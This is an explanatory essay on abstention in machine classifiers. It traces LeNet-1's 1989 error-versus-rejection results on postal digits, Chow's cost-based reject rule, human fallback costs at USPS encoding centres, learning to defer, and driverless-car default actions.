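# Error rate versus rejection rate: what the LeNet-1 postal-code results show about abstention as a safety mechanism

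## What the 1989 postal-code result measured

LeNet-1 is a small neural network that researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey, built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. It was one of the first networks to learn a practical image-recognition task more or less directly from pixels. Its best-known result is an error rate of 1% with a rejection rate of about 9%. A simple rule rejected any digit for which the network's output was weak or ambiguous, and the Post Office could sort that envelope by other means.

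Engineers call this rejection or abstention. It is appealing beyond mail sorting because nobody knows how to eliminate all the mistakes learned systems make. If a rule can pick out most of the doubtful cases in advance, a system too unreliable to answer everything may still be safe to use on the rest. The 1989 result looks like early evidence for this, but how much evidence it provides depends on what the researchers counted.

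Suppose a system receives *n* cases, declines *r* of them, and gets *e* of the remaining *n* − *r* wrong. The rejection rate is *r*/*n*, and the coverage, the share of cases answered, is 1 − *r*/*n*. The error rate among answered cases, *e*/(*n* − *r*), is now called selective risk. It differs from the raw error rate, which is the share of all cases the system gets wrong when it has to answer every one. The system declines a case when a confidence score computed from the model's output falls below a fixed threshold. A stricter threshold lowers the coverage and, if wrong answers tend to get lower scores, the selective risk as well.

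### The digits and the network

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues used 9,298 handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Many people had written them, with many kinds of pens and widely varying care. The team trained the network on 7,291 of these digits and tested it on the other 2,007. They also added 2,549 printed digits to the training set and 700 to the test set, choosing test fonts that did not occur in the training data. The paper gives the total number of printed digits as 3,349, which is 100 more than the sum of those two figures.

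The network classified images of single digits that other software had already cut out. Postal Service contractors had located the code on each envelope, converted it to black and white and segmented it into digits. Segmentation is hard because handwritten digits can touch their neighbours or break into separate strokes. Broken 5s were a common problem.

An error rate like 1% depends heavily on the test data. The laboratory's first collection held 1,200 digits, each written in a box by one of 12 friends of the researchers. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recalled in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995) that recognisers soon passed 99% accuracy on it, and the group dropped it as too easy. The Buffalo digits were much harder. Jane Bromley and Eduard Säckinger read the test digits by eye and got 2.5% of them wrong on average, so even a human reader would have needed to decline some digits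 to reach 1%.

The network's input is a digit scaled to 16 by 16 grey pixels. The first layer slides four filters, each 5 by 5 pixels, across the image and records how strongly each responds at each place. The second layer averages those responses over small blocks, so the exact position of a stroke matters less. Two more layers repeat these steps with twelve filter maps, and a final layer has ten output units, one per digit. Training pushes the correct digit's unit towards +1 and the other nine towards −1. In use, the most active unit gives the answer. Because each filter applies the same weights everywhere in the image, the network has only 2,578 independent parameters for its 98,442 connections. Training took 30 passes through the data and about three days on a Sun workstation.

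With no option to decline, the trained network got 1.1% of its training digits wrong and 3.4% of the 2,707 test digits.

### A rule with three thresholds

Le Cun and colleagues remarked that a user cares less about this raw error rate than about how many digits have to go unread to reach a given accuracy. They therefore fixed the error at 1% and measured the rejections. Their rule uses two of the ten outputs, the highest (*a*₁) and the second highest (*a*₂). The system answers only if

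*a*₁ > *t*₁, *a*₂ < *t*₂ and *a*₁ − *a*₂ > *t*<sub>d</sub>,

where *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*<sub>d</sub> are thresholds. The first condition screens out an image that does not much resemble any digit, such as a stray scrap of ink. The second screens out an image that resembles two digits, say a 4 whose top has nearly closed into a 9.

The third condition, on the gap between the highest output and the runner-up, has an effect only when *t*<sub>d</sub> is larger than *t*₁ − *t*₂, because any digit with its highest output above *t*₁ and its runner-up below *t*₂ already has a gap larger than that difference. When *t*<sub>d</sub> is larger, the condition rejects digits that narrowly pass both of the other tests. For example, take the invented values *t*₁ = 0.3, *t*₂ = 0 and *t*<sub>d</sub> = 0.6, since the paper doesn't give the real ones. A digit with outputs of 0.35 and −0.1 passes the first two tests,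 but its gap is only 0.45, so the system rejects it.

On the complete test set, which included printed digits, the best result was a rejection rate of 5.7% at a 1% error rate. On the handwritten digits alone, it was a rejection rate of 9% at a 1% error rate, which is the result given in the paper's abstract.

The paper stresses that the thresholds were chosen using performance on the test set itself. The search was for values of *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*<sub>d</sub> that reached 1% error with as few rejections as possible, on digits whose correct answers were already known. Some of the resulting fit will be luck. One combination may beat another because two or three misread digits happen to fall just on the rejected side of the line, which will not be repeated in the next batch of envelopes. On new mail from the same post office, one should therefore expect somewhat more than 1% error or somewhat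 more than 9% rejection. The difference is probably modest, since three adjustable numbers do not leave much room to overfit 2,007 cases, but measuring it would have required a separate set of labelled digits for choosing the thresholds.

### What the percentages come to in digits

An error rate of 3.4% on 2,707 digits is about 92 errors. None of them were on the 700 printed digits, which were in unfamiliar fonts, so the raw error rate on the handwritten digits was about 4.6%.

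Rejecting 9% of the 2,007 handwritten digits removes about 181 and leaves 1,826. If the 1% refers to the answered digits, as it does in the group's other papers, about 18 errors remain among those answers. In that case, the rule rejected about 74 of the 92 digits that the network had misread. The network had read the other 107 or so rejected digits correctly.

Rejection caught four in five errors, a respectable share, and discarded under 6% of the correct readings. A rejected digit was still more likely to have been read correctly than incorrectly. But about 41% of the rejected digits were errors, compared with 4.6% of the handwritten test digits overall, so the network's outputs carried information about which answers to doubt.

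The 5.7% rejection rate for the complete test set shows how easy cases can make a pair of error and rejection rates misleading. Rejecting 5.7% of 2,707 digits leaves 2,553 answers, so a 1% error rate permits 25 or 26 mistakes. Every mistake was on a handwritten digit, which puts the selective risk on handwriting at 1.3% or 1.4%. The same network could make more mistakes on handwriting and stay within 1% because the test set included 700 digits that it never got wrong.

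The two results also give a rough idea of how the benefit of rejecting more digits diminishes. The first 154 or so rejections removed about 66 errors, or more than two for every five digits rejected. Raising the total to 181 removed perhaps seven more, or about one for every four additional digits rejected. These figures are approximate because the thresholds were tuned separately for the two sets and some of the 154 rejected digits may have been printed.

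The selective risk is imprecise because it is based on only 18 errors. Chance alone would change that count by about four from one batch of 2,007 digits to the next, so the selective risk would vary between roughly 0.8% and 1.2% with no change in the system. In 1995 LeCun and colleagues wrote that they had grown uncomfortable with this test set once error rates fell to around 3%, or 60 errors, which is more than three times the number behind the rejection result.

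### Where the errors came from

Le Cun and colleagues attributed about half of the errors to faulty segmentation and another quarter to wrong labels in the database. Some of the remaining images were ambiguous even to people, and in a few cases the network failed for no reason they could see. If these shares refer to the 92 raw errors, then some 46 came from segmentation and 23 from labelling, which leaves 23 for everything else. The 1995 account's figure for digits damaged by segmentation, about 2% of the test set or some 40 images, is roughly consistent with this.

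A wrong label can make a correct reading count as an error. If a clear 3 is labeled as an 8 in the database and the network outputs 3, the error count rises by one, even though the letter would have gone to the right place. A confidence rule will seldom reject such a digit, because the image is clear. To bring the counted errors down to 18, the thresholds may have had to discard more good readings than the network's real mistakes required. To that extent, the 9% overstates how much rejection those mistakes called for.

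Segmentation errors can also lead to a wrong answer instead of a rejection. The 1995 paper gives the example of a 7 that has lost its top bar, so that the network receives only a vertical stroke. That image looks like a well-formed 1, so the network may well produce a strong output for 1 and weak outputs for everything else. All three conditions then hold, and the system answers with a wrong code. Changing the thresholds helps little, because the bar was lost before the network received the image and nothing in the image shows that it is missing.

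### Which network, and which figures

Summaries tend to confuse the 1989 result with others in the same series. The first system in the series, from 1988, was a hybrid. In *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, Denker, Gardner and colleagues thinned the strokes of each digit with classical image processing, located features such as line endings with 49 hand-designed templates, and trained only a two-layer network on the result. They wanted a confidence score because an unread digit costs the Post Office less than a misdirected letter, and they computed it by comparing the most active output with the runner-up. On roughly 10,000 digits from the same Buffalo mail, the system misclassified about 6% when it answered every time. When it rejected 14% of the digits, it misclassified 1% of the rest.

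Two papers followed in 1989. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, by LeCun, Boser and colleagues in *Neural Computation*, describes a network with 9,760 free parameters in which all the filters were learned. The network misread 102 of the 2,007 handwritten test digits, or 5.0%. The conference paper with the 9% figure describes a successor, which the team derived by pruning about three quarters of the free parameters.

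The name LeNet-1 came later, but the network that LeCun and colleagues call "LeNet 1" in 1995 has the same layers as the pruned network: four maps of 24 by 24 units, averaged down to 12 by 12, then twelve maps of 8 by 8, averaged down to 4 by 4, and ten outputs. The 1% error rate and 9% rejection rate are therefore LeNet-1's, while the 5.0% error rate is its predecessor's. Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* gives a success rate of 95%, which matches the predecessor's raw result, and describes the 9,298 items as zip codes, although each was a single digit.

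For the 1995 comparison, the group retrained LeNet-1 on 60,000 digits from MNIST, a new collection, and tested it on 10,000 others. They had built MNIST by remixing data from a national competition in which the training and test digits came from different kinds of writers. They also set a stricter target of 0.5% error on the digits that remained after rejection. Without rejection, LeNet-1 misread 1.7% of the test digits, and it had to reject 3.7% to meet the target. The best system, "boosted" LeNet-4, was a committee of three larger networks in which the second and third were trained on digits that were difficult for the earlier ones. It misread 0.7% without rejection and had to reject only 0.5% to meet the target.

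The last three columns give counts per 1,000 test digits, calculated from the published rates, to make the series easier to compare.

| System and test data | Target error among answers | Raw errors | Rejected | Errors left | Errors caught | Correct readings discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 hybrid, Buffalo digits (Denker and colleagues) | 1% | 60 | 140 | 9 | 51 | 89 |
| LeNet-1, handwritten Buffalo digits (Le Cun and colleagues) | 1% | 46 | 90 | 9 | 37 | 53 |
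| LeNet-1, handwritten and printed (Le Cun and colleagues) | 1% | 34 | 57 | 9 | 25 | 32 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST (LeCun and colleagues) | 0.5% | 17 | 37 | 5 | 12 | 25 |
| Boosted LeNet-4, MNIST (LeCun and colleagues) | 0.5% | 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

LeNet-1 appears in three rows of the table, with a different result in each. On MNIST, the same design reached half the error rate with well under half the rejections, but the digits were different and there were several times more of them to train on. A pair of figures like "1% error and 9% rejection" therefore describes a network together with the data used, and one cannot assume that the same network would match it on other data.

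The 1995 results also show that rejection depends on two separate things, how often a classifier is wrong and how well its confidence score sorts wrong answers from right ones. LeNet-4 had a raw error rate of 1.1%, and the rate stayed the same when the group replaced the network's last layer with either of two other kinds of classifier. But the rejections needed to reach 0.5% error fell from 1.8% to 1.6% with one replacement and to 1.4% with the other. The replacements gave their mistakes lower confidence relative to their correct answers, so fewer correct readings had to be rejected along with the mistakes.

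The network's error rate was 4.6% when it answered every test digit. The usual summary, 1% error and 9% rejection, is correct but misleading, because readers can easily take the 1% for that error rate and the 9% for a minor inconvenience. The 1% is also a share of the answered digits, while the 9% is a share of all digits. This difference hardly matters at 91% coverage, where the 18 errors are 0.9% of all 2,007 digits, but it would matter a great deal for a system that declined nine cases in ten. A 1% error rate on answered cases would then mean an error on one case in a thousand overall, and the system would be nearly useless.

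### From digits to whole codes

A sorting machine needs all five digits of a postal code, and the rates for whole codes are rather different from those for single digits. Suppose each digit has a 9% chance of rejection, each answered digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the digits of a code are independent. Then 0.91⁵, or 62%, of codes have no rejected digit. Of those, 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, contain at least one error.

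For 1,000 letters, that means about 593 codes read correctly, 31 misread and 376 left for other handling. Without rejection, at 4.6% error per digit, about 209 codes would be misread. Rejection cuts the number of misread codes to less than a sixth, but leaves more than a third of the mail for other handling. For only 1% of accepted codes to be misread, the error rate among answered digits would have to be about 0.2%. That is about four errors in the 1989 test set, far too few for setting three thresholds.

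A later experiment from the same laboratory can be used to check the assumption that errors on different digits are independent. In *Multi-Digit Recognition Using A Space Displacement Neural Network*, Matan, Burges and colleagues trained an extended version of the digit network to read whole five-digit codes, separating and recognising the digits in one process. They tested it on 3,000 images with no rejection. It read between 86% and 92% of digits correctly, depending on their position in the code. If the errors had been independent, it would have read about 54% of codes without a mistake, but it read 66.3%. About 14% of codes had two or more wrong digits, compared with nearer 11% expected under independence.

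So errors cluster within codes. A careless writer may write all five digits badly, and one bad cut can spoil the digits on both sides of it. If rejections cluster in the same way, the calculation above is too pessimistic, and more than 62% of codes would have no rejected digit. The share of those codes containing an error would probably be below 5% too, since several errors would often fall in one code, and a code with one misread digit would be more likely to have another digit that the rule rejects. It is hard to say how much these figures would change, because Matan and colleagues were working on a harder task, with a much higher error rate per digit.

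The dependence between neighbouring digits also makes the confidence scores less reliable. Denker and Burges (1992), in *Image Segmentation and Recognition*, found that a very good recogniser of single characters is not, in general, a good basis for reading several at once. In their earlier design, the recogniser's scores for each candidate piece of ink had to add up to one over the ten digits. A badly cut piece that happens to look like a digit can then score as well as a properly cut one, and two incompatible ways of dividing the same code can both receive excellent scores. They instead scored each complete reading of the code first and normalised only afterwards, over all the competing readings, so that the final probability reflects evidence of a bad cut. A machine needs that probability to decide whether to accept its reading of a five-digit code, and cannot get it by multiplying five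 separate digit confidences.

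## Rejection as a cost to be traded against error

How high that probability should be before a machine accepts its reading depends on what a refusal costs. In 1988, Denker and colleagues said they wanted "to minimize the cost of the whole operation", rather than classify the most digits or make the fewest errors. Since a misread letter costs much more than an unread one, the Post Office should accept a good many unread letters to avoid a few misread ones, though how many still has to be worked out.

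C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, had done so three decades earlier. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), he considered machines that read characters degraded by poor printing or noise in the reading device. He treated each reading as a decision with consequences and looked for the policy with the lowest expected cost.

### Chow's rule

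Let a correct answer cost 0, an error cost 1 and a rejection cost *d*. For a given image, let *p* be the probability of the most likely digit. If the system answers, it should give that digit, since any other is more likely to be wrong. The answer will be an error with probability 1 − *p*, so answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Rejecting costs *d* whatever the image. Answering is at least as cheap when 1 − *p* ≤ *d*, so the system should answer when

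*p* ≥ 1 − *d*

and reject otherwise. If the decision on one image has no effect on the cost of any other, taking the cheaper option each time also gives the lowest total.

If a misrouted letter costs five times as much as a rejected one, then *d* is 0.2, and the machine should answer only when the most likely digit has a probability of at least 0.8. The costs can be measured in cents or in minutes of labour, because only their ratio matters. With ten possible digits, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 0.1, so the machine should never reject if *d* is above 0.9.

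In *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, Combes and Ferrie (2015) applied Chow's analysis to quantum experiments in which physicists discard inconclusive measurements. They found that when discarding carries no penalty, rejecting every outcome is as good as any other policy, and one might as well not run the experiment. Likewise, a mail-sorting machine that rejects every envelope never misroutes one, so a low error rate is not an achievement unless rejections also carry a penalty.

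The Bell Labs group never published such a cost for LeNet-1. They set a target of 1% error and minimised rejections. A target is often easier to state than a cost, because errors and rejections may come in units that are hard to compare, such as a missed tumour and an hour of a radiologist's time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both problems have the same kind of solution. Whether one minimises total cost, caps the selective risk and maximises coverage, or fixes the coverage and minimises the selective risk, the best policy is to rank cases by their expected loss and reject those above some cutoff. Cases exactly at the cutoff may need a coin toss. The formulations differ only in how one finds the cutoff, so a 1% error target implies a cost for rejection.

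The proof also implies that under a 1% cap on selective risk, the cutoff for an individual case is usually well above 1%. The system can answer a digit with a 10% or 20% chance of error as long as enough easy digits keep the average down. The cap limits the average error rate across all answered digits, so it guarantees little about the doubtful ones just inside the cutoff.

### The slope of the trade-off

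One can read the implied price off the curve of errors against rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, wrote both rates as integrals. Let *t* = 1 − *d* be the threshold, and let *f*(*w*) describe how often the top probability takes the value *w*. The rejection rate *R* is the share of cases below the threshold, and the error rate *E*, as a share of all cases, adds up the chance of error over the cases above it:

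*R*(*t*) = ∫<sub>*w* < *t*</sub> *f*(*w*) d*w*

*E*(*t*) = ∫<sub>*w* ≥ *t*</sub> (1 − *w*) *f*(*w*) d*w*

Now raise the threshold very slightly. A thin band of cases, all with a top probability close to *t*, moves from answered to rejected. The rejection rate rises by the size of that band. A fraction 1 − *t* of the band would have been errors, so the error rate falls by 1 − *t* times as much. Hence

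d*E*/d*R* = −(1 − *t*) = −*d*.

At the best operating point, the last case rejected had a probability *d* of being an error. If the probability were higher, rejecting a few more cases would be worthwhile, and if it were lower, the system would have rejected too many. As Combes and Ferrie point out, the curve is steep at first and then flattens, because the system rejects the most doubtful cases first.

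In the 1989 results, removing one more error near LeNet-1's published setting took about four more rejections, so this slope was roughly a quarter. That setting would be right if a misread digit were about four times as bad as a rejected one. If it were twenty times as bad, the group should have rejected a good deal more than 9%.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, also concluded from the same relation that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate alone. Suppose that tightening the permitted chance of error from 5% to 4% makes the machine reject ten more digits in a thousand. Those ten each had a 4% to 5% chance of being wrong, so they would have contributed about 0.45 errors. Adding up all such bands below the cutoff gives the expected errors among the answers. If the probabilities are right, the Post Office could in principle estimate the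 error rate on live mail by counting how many digits the machine would reject at each threshold, without knowing the correct reading of any digit.

The simple slope holds only if the error rate is measured as a share of all cases. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, derived a slope of (*S* − *q*)/(1 − *R*) for selective risk, *S*, where *q* is the chance that the next rejected case is an error. If *q* equals *S*, the system is in effect rejecting at random, and the selective risk does not change.

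Geist and Wilkinson, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had the best data on this trade-off at the time. More than 25 organisations had entered a reading competition linked to the Census, with a test set of 58,646 isolated digits. Most supplied a confidence score for each answer, so Geist and Wilkinson could trace the full curve of error against rejection for each of those systems. One formula with three adjustable numbers fitted nearly all the curves up to 15% rejection. The table uses the published fit for one of AT&T's entries. The last two columns are calculated from that fit, and the final one gives the ratio of costs at which Chow's rule would stop at that rejection rate.

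| Rejection rate | Selective risk | Chance that the next rejected digit is an error | Cost of an error, in rejections, that justifies stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% | 61% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 1.4% | 23% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 0.7% | 8% | 12 |
| 15% | 0.4% | 3% | 31 |

Rejecting one digit in twenty reduces the selective risk from 3.3% to 1.4%. Once the machine has rejected 15% of digits, about 30 of every 31 further rejections are digits it had read correctly. Someone who thinks an error is a hundred times worse than a rejection would still reject more.

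Geist and Wilkinson called this pattern "inherently inefficient". With a perfect confidence score, a system would reject every error and nothing else, so the AT&T system could have reached zero errors by rejecting 3.3% of the digits. But in the fitted formula, the chance of catching an error falls as fewer errors remain. They were surprised that 23 of the 26 systems fell within a narrow band of rejection efficiency, even though the systems used quite different methods and their raw error rates differed by a factor of more than five. They wondered whether the digits themselves might be responsible, in which case rejection would improve only if recognition did.

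### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow assumed that the designer knows the true probability of each digit given the image, which nobody does in practice. LeNet-1's outputs were not meant as probabilities, and its thresholds came from trial and error on labelled digits.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera et al., 2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong. As an invented example, suppose *d* = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. The network is overconfident about 1s and is right only 70% of the time when it gives a 1 a probability of 0.85. It is underconfident about 8s and is right 90% of the time when it gives an 8 a probability of 0.75. The rule then answers these 1s at an expected cost of 0.3 each, more than the 0.2 for rejecting them, and rejects these 8s, although answering them would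 have an expected cost of only 0.1. Raising the common threshold would reject more unreliable 1s but also more reliable 8s, and lowering it would accept more of both.

Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class. In this example, a higher threshold for 1s and a lower one for 8s would fix both problems. In their tests on remote-sensing images from several kinds of sensor, separate thresholds did better than a single one. They work when the bias is roughly the same throughout a class, but can do little if the network gives all the 1s the same score and is overconfident about only some of them. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) instead determines which region to reject during training, rather than setting a threshold afterward.

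How accurate the probability estimates must be depends on how they are used. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the fact that Chow's rule only needs to know which side of 1 − *d* each probability falls on. If *d* is below one half, at most one class can be above that threshold. Ten yes-or-no classifiers, one for each digit, can therefore reproduce the rule without estimating any probability exactly, and the system rejects when all ten output no. Meeting a target error rate requires even less. Franc and colleagues showed that a score only has to rank cases correctly by risk, since labelled data can then be used to set the threshold. A network that outputs 99% when it should output 90% is still usable if its overestimates don't change the ranking.

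Getting the order right is still difficult. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows why for cross-entropy, the penalty most often used to train classifiers. Under that penalty, the best rejection decision depends partly on the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The ideal rule would therefore reject an image if it is ambiguous or if the model's probabilities for it are far from the true ones. A model's output can show that an image is ambiguous, but it can't directly show how far off the probabilities are, because the true probabilities are unknown.

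### Reading bank checks

The Bell Labs researchers later applied the same trade-off to bank checks. Their system, described in 1998, finds the amount written in figures, considers many ways of cutting it into characters, and picks the best reading that forms a valid sum of money. It then estimates the probability of that reading given the image, the quantity used in Chow's rule, and rejects the check if the estimate is too low.

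A bank had told the researchers that a check-reading machine would be worth buying once it could read half of the checks with less than 1% error, leaving the rest to human operators. The researchers wrote this as 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% wrong. On 646 business checks with machine-printed amounts, the new system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and misread 1%. An earlier system had read 68% of the same checks correctly, rejected 31% and misread 1%.

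These percentages are all shares of every check, including the rejected ones, whereas the 1% in the LeNet-1 results is a share of the answers only. Comparing them requires dividing the check errors by the number of checks the machine did not reject.

| | Correct | Rejected | Wrong, of all checks | Wrong, of checks read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's minimum | 50% | 49% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Earlier system | 68% | 31% | 1% | 1.4% |
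| 1998 system | 82% | 17% | 1% | 1.2% |

The bank's minimum thus allowed one error in every 51 checks read, nearly twice the stated 1%. The condition is easy to misread because "less than 1% error on half of the checks" could also mean 1% of that half. By the first column of errors, the new system was no more accurate than the old one and only rejected fewer checks. By the second, it was also slightly more accurate, but 1% of 646 checks is only six or seven errors, and an equally good system could easily have made four or nine.

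The bank's requirement also suggests roughly how much it thought an error cost. At the minimum, the machine handles 51 of every 100 checks without an operator and misreads one of them. If the machine only just paid for itself at that point, the bank put the cost of a misread check at no more than 51 times that of keying one by hand, and probably less, because the machine also costs money. The 1998 system saved 83 keyings for each error. NCR built it into its check readers, and from June 1996 banks across the United States used it on millions of checks a day.

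This is the strongest case for rejection. If the machine had to read every check, it would make more errors than a bank would tolerate. It was still worth having because banks already employed people to read checks, and they could keep reading the difficult ones.

### What happened to the rejected mail

The Postal Service had to build its fallback from scratch. *Performing Remote Barcoding In-House Costs More Than Contracting Out* (1995), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, describes how it worked. When a machine couldn't read an address, it sent an image of the letter over a telephone line to an office that might be in another state. An operator there typed in enough of the address for the equipment to print a barcode on the envelope, which later sorting machines read instead of the address.

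The Postal Service started with two test sites in 1991 and expected better reading machines to eventually make the operators unnecessary. By 1995 it no longer planned an end date and intended to open up to 75 centres, handling the equivalent of 23 billion letters a year. GAO estimated this would take at least 17,000 operators. Over 36 weeks in 1994 and 1995, the centres run by the Postal Service keyed about 2.8 billion images at $28.18 per thousand. At the slightly higher rate GAO expected once more permanent staff joined, 23 billion images would cost about $700 million a year.

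A single rejection therefore cost a little under three cents. If one treats a digit as a whole address, the LeNet-1 setting, with its ratio of about four to one, would make sense if a misrouted letter cost around eleven cents. Unlike Chow's *d*, though, the real cost of a rejection varied. A sorting plant could ask for a partial barcode, which was quicker to type but left more expensive sorting for later. Before an operator handled the rejected addresses, a slower computer with the same basic technology but more time for each image tried again to read them. The Postal Service expected this cheaper step to remove about a quarter of the keying.

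The machines depended on a large human workforce. The centres once employed about 32,000 operators, according to The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union. In the 1990s the machines could read fewer than half of the addresses they were given, according to USPS Link's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024), so rejection was the normal outcome. They now read about 99%, and fewer people write letters by hand. Of the 55 centres open in the late 1990s, only the one in Salt Lake City is left. In 2024 it still had more than 730 people working around the clock to process 2.3 million images a day.

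USPS Link's *Key player*, an undated profile of a supervisor at the centre, puts the operators' pace at about 900 images an hour, with about 3.5 seconds to look at each image, decide what it needs and type it in. In the 1990s operators managed around 750 an hour. Contractors earned a bonus for exceeding 650 and paid a penalty for falling below 640.

The operators' error rate is much harder to establish. GAO reported that accuracy standards were similar everywhere, but only contractors faced a penalty for missing them. The programme that measured errors at contractors' sites did not yet cover Postal Service sites, where management and the unions were still negotiating over how to check accuracy. The auditors could therefore compare the cost of a rejected letter at the two kinds of site to the cent, but not how many of those letters then went to the wrong place.

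### Errors among the rejected cases

Those errors matter because Chow's *d* is supposed to include everything that follows from a rejection. If an operator misreads an address, the letter goes astray just as it would have if the machine had misread it.

On the 1989 test set, LeNet-1 rejected 181 digits and made 18 errors on the rest. If human readers misread 10% of the rejected digits, they would add another 18 errors, doubling the total to 36. The operation as a whole would then be wrong on 1.8% of digits, while the published figure would still be 1% because it covers only the digits the network accepted. Even so, 36 errors is far fewer than the 92 the network made when it rejected nothing. It had misread about 41% of the rejected digits, so handing them to people reduces errors as long as people misread a smaller share.

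The guess that people would misread 10% of the rejected digits falls within a plausible range. Human readers averaged 2.5% error on the test digits, or about 50 errors in 2,007. They would misread four or five of the 181 rejected digits if those were no harder for people than the rest, and 50, or 28%, if all their errors fell on rejected digits. The true figure must lie between these, because digits that confuse a network often confuse people, but some of the 50 were probably clear digits with wrong labels, which the network would seldom have rejected.

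In the same period, Geist read 10,000 of the Census digits himself. He declined to answer on 122 that he found ambiguous and misread 0.35% of the rest. At the same rejection rate, every machine in the competition had more than four times his error rate. If a machine rejected 900 of those digits, including all 122 ambiguous ones, and an operator who had to answer guessed right on half of the 122, the operator would make 61 errors. That is about 7% of the rejected digits, not counting any mistakes on the legible ones. So a 10% error rate on rejected digits isn't unreasonable when the digits are isolated.

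This may be too pessimistic for real mail. A fallback works best when it has information the machine lacked, and an operator at an encoding centre sees the whole address, whereas the network saw only one digit that other software had cut out. The missing top bar of a 7 may be visible in the full image, and the name of the town can resolve doubts about the postal code. About half of LeNet-1's errors came from digits that had been cut out badly, and a person looking at the whole envelope would avoid many of them.

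Operators make mistakes, which also limits how much rejection is worthwhile, even if labour is free. In the AT&T curve above, the chance that the next rejected digit is an error falls below 10% once the machine has rejected about 9% of digits. If operators misread one in ten of the digits beyond that point, further rejections add more errors than they remove. Operators would probably do better than that on these clearer digits, so the real limit is likely to be higher. Measuring only the machine's selective risk would not reveal this limit, because that risk keeps falling as the machine rejects more.

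### Choosing between the machine and the person

Chow's rule can take this into account if the fixed cost *d* gives way to one that varies from case to case. Let *c* be the cost of a person's time and *h* the probability that the person gets this particular case wrong. Handing it over costs *c* + *h*, so the machine should answer when

1 − *p* ≤ *c* + *h*.

Researchers call this learning to defer. It can reverse the decisions of an ordinary confidence threshold. Suppose *c* is 0.05. If the machine has a 30% chance of misreading a badly smudged digit and the operator has a 28% chance, the digit should stay with the machine, because the operator would reduce the chance of error by only 2 percentage points. If the machine has a 10% chance of misreading another digit and the operator has a 1% chance, that digit should go to the operator. A rule that looks only at the machine's confidence would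 send the smudged digit to the operator first.

Estimating *h* is difficult because it requires records of how people did on the same cases, but medicine has such records. In 2023, researchers at Google and elsewhere published CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. CoDoC uses the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the eventual diagnosis from past cases to find the scores at which the AI has been more reliable than the clinician. On a set of British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two clinicians, missed no more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by about two thirds.

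That result came from stored decisions that the clinicians had made while reading an ordinary mix of scans, without knowing that a computer would later pass them only some of the cases. Clinicians who read only difficult cases, or who assume that the machine has already dealt with the obvious ones, may perform differently.

MASAI, a later Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, tested a more cautious arrangement in working clinics. An AI score determined whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram, and the radiologists could also see what the AI had marked. Compared with standard double reading, results published in 2025 showed 44% fewer readings and more cancers found at screening, and results from 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common. The trial supports using a machine's score to decide where human attention should go. It is weaker evidence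 for letting the machine answer alone, because at least one radiologist still looked at every scan.

People can also rely too heavily on the machine they are meant to correct. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors with some training in AI diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for those who got sound advice. Likewise, if an operator's screen shows the machine's best guess next to a rejected image, the operator will sometimes accept it, letting through errors that the threshold had caught.

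### When no default is harmless

A rejected envelope can wait until someone has time to read it. The delay is a nuisance, and it falls more often on people whose handwriting the machine reads badly, but it rarely injures anyone, which is much of the reason rejection is appealing as a safety measure. A car in traffic can't simply wait, because stopping, pulling over and driving on are all actions, and any of them may hurt someone.

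On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, which Cruise had chosen as the safe response to a collision. She was underneath the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet. Doing nothing would have been much safer. In Chow's terms, the designers had assumed a small *d* for pulling over, which in this situation was the worst action available.

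Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a crash of this kind. Staying put can also be wrong, for instance on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. The software can only choose the right default if it has classified the car's surroundings correctly, and it may need a default because it failed to do that.

Waymo, another driverless taxi company, ran into a different problem when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The company says they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

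The derivation of Chow's rule assumed that rejecting one case doesn't change the penalty for rejecting another. That assumption failed in the blackout, because each request caused little trouble when few cars sent them but much more when many cars sent them at the same time for the same reason. The Post Office would face a mild version of this problem if a batch of faint printing raised the rejection rate from 9% to 12%. The same operators would have a third more work, but the letters could wait overnight.

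Engineers can reply that these are faults in particular fallbacks and that better design can fix them. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer confirmations. A company can also keep spare staff for bad days, put a cheaper automatic check ahead of the human one, as the Postal Service did, or give the car several defaults and test each as thoroughly as the driving. These measures are consistent with the cost view, which requires only that *d* reflect the actual cost of a rejection at that moment.

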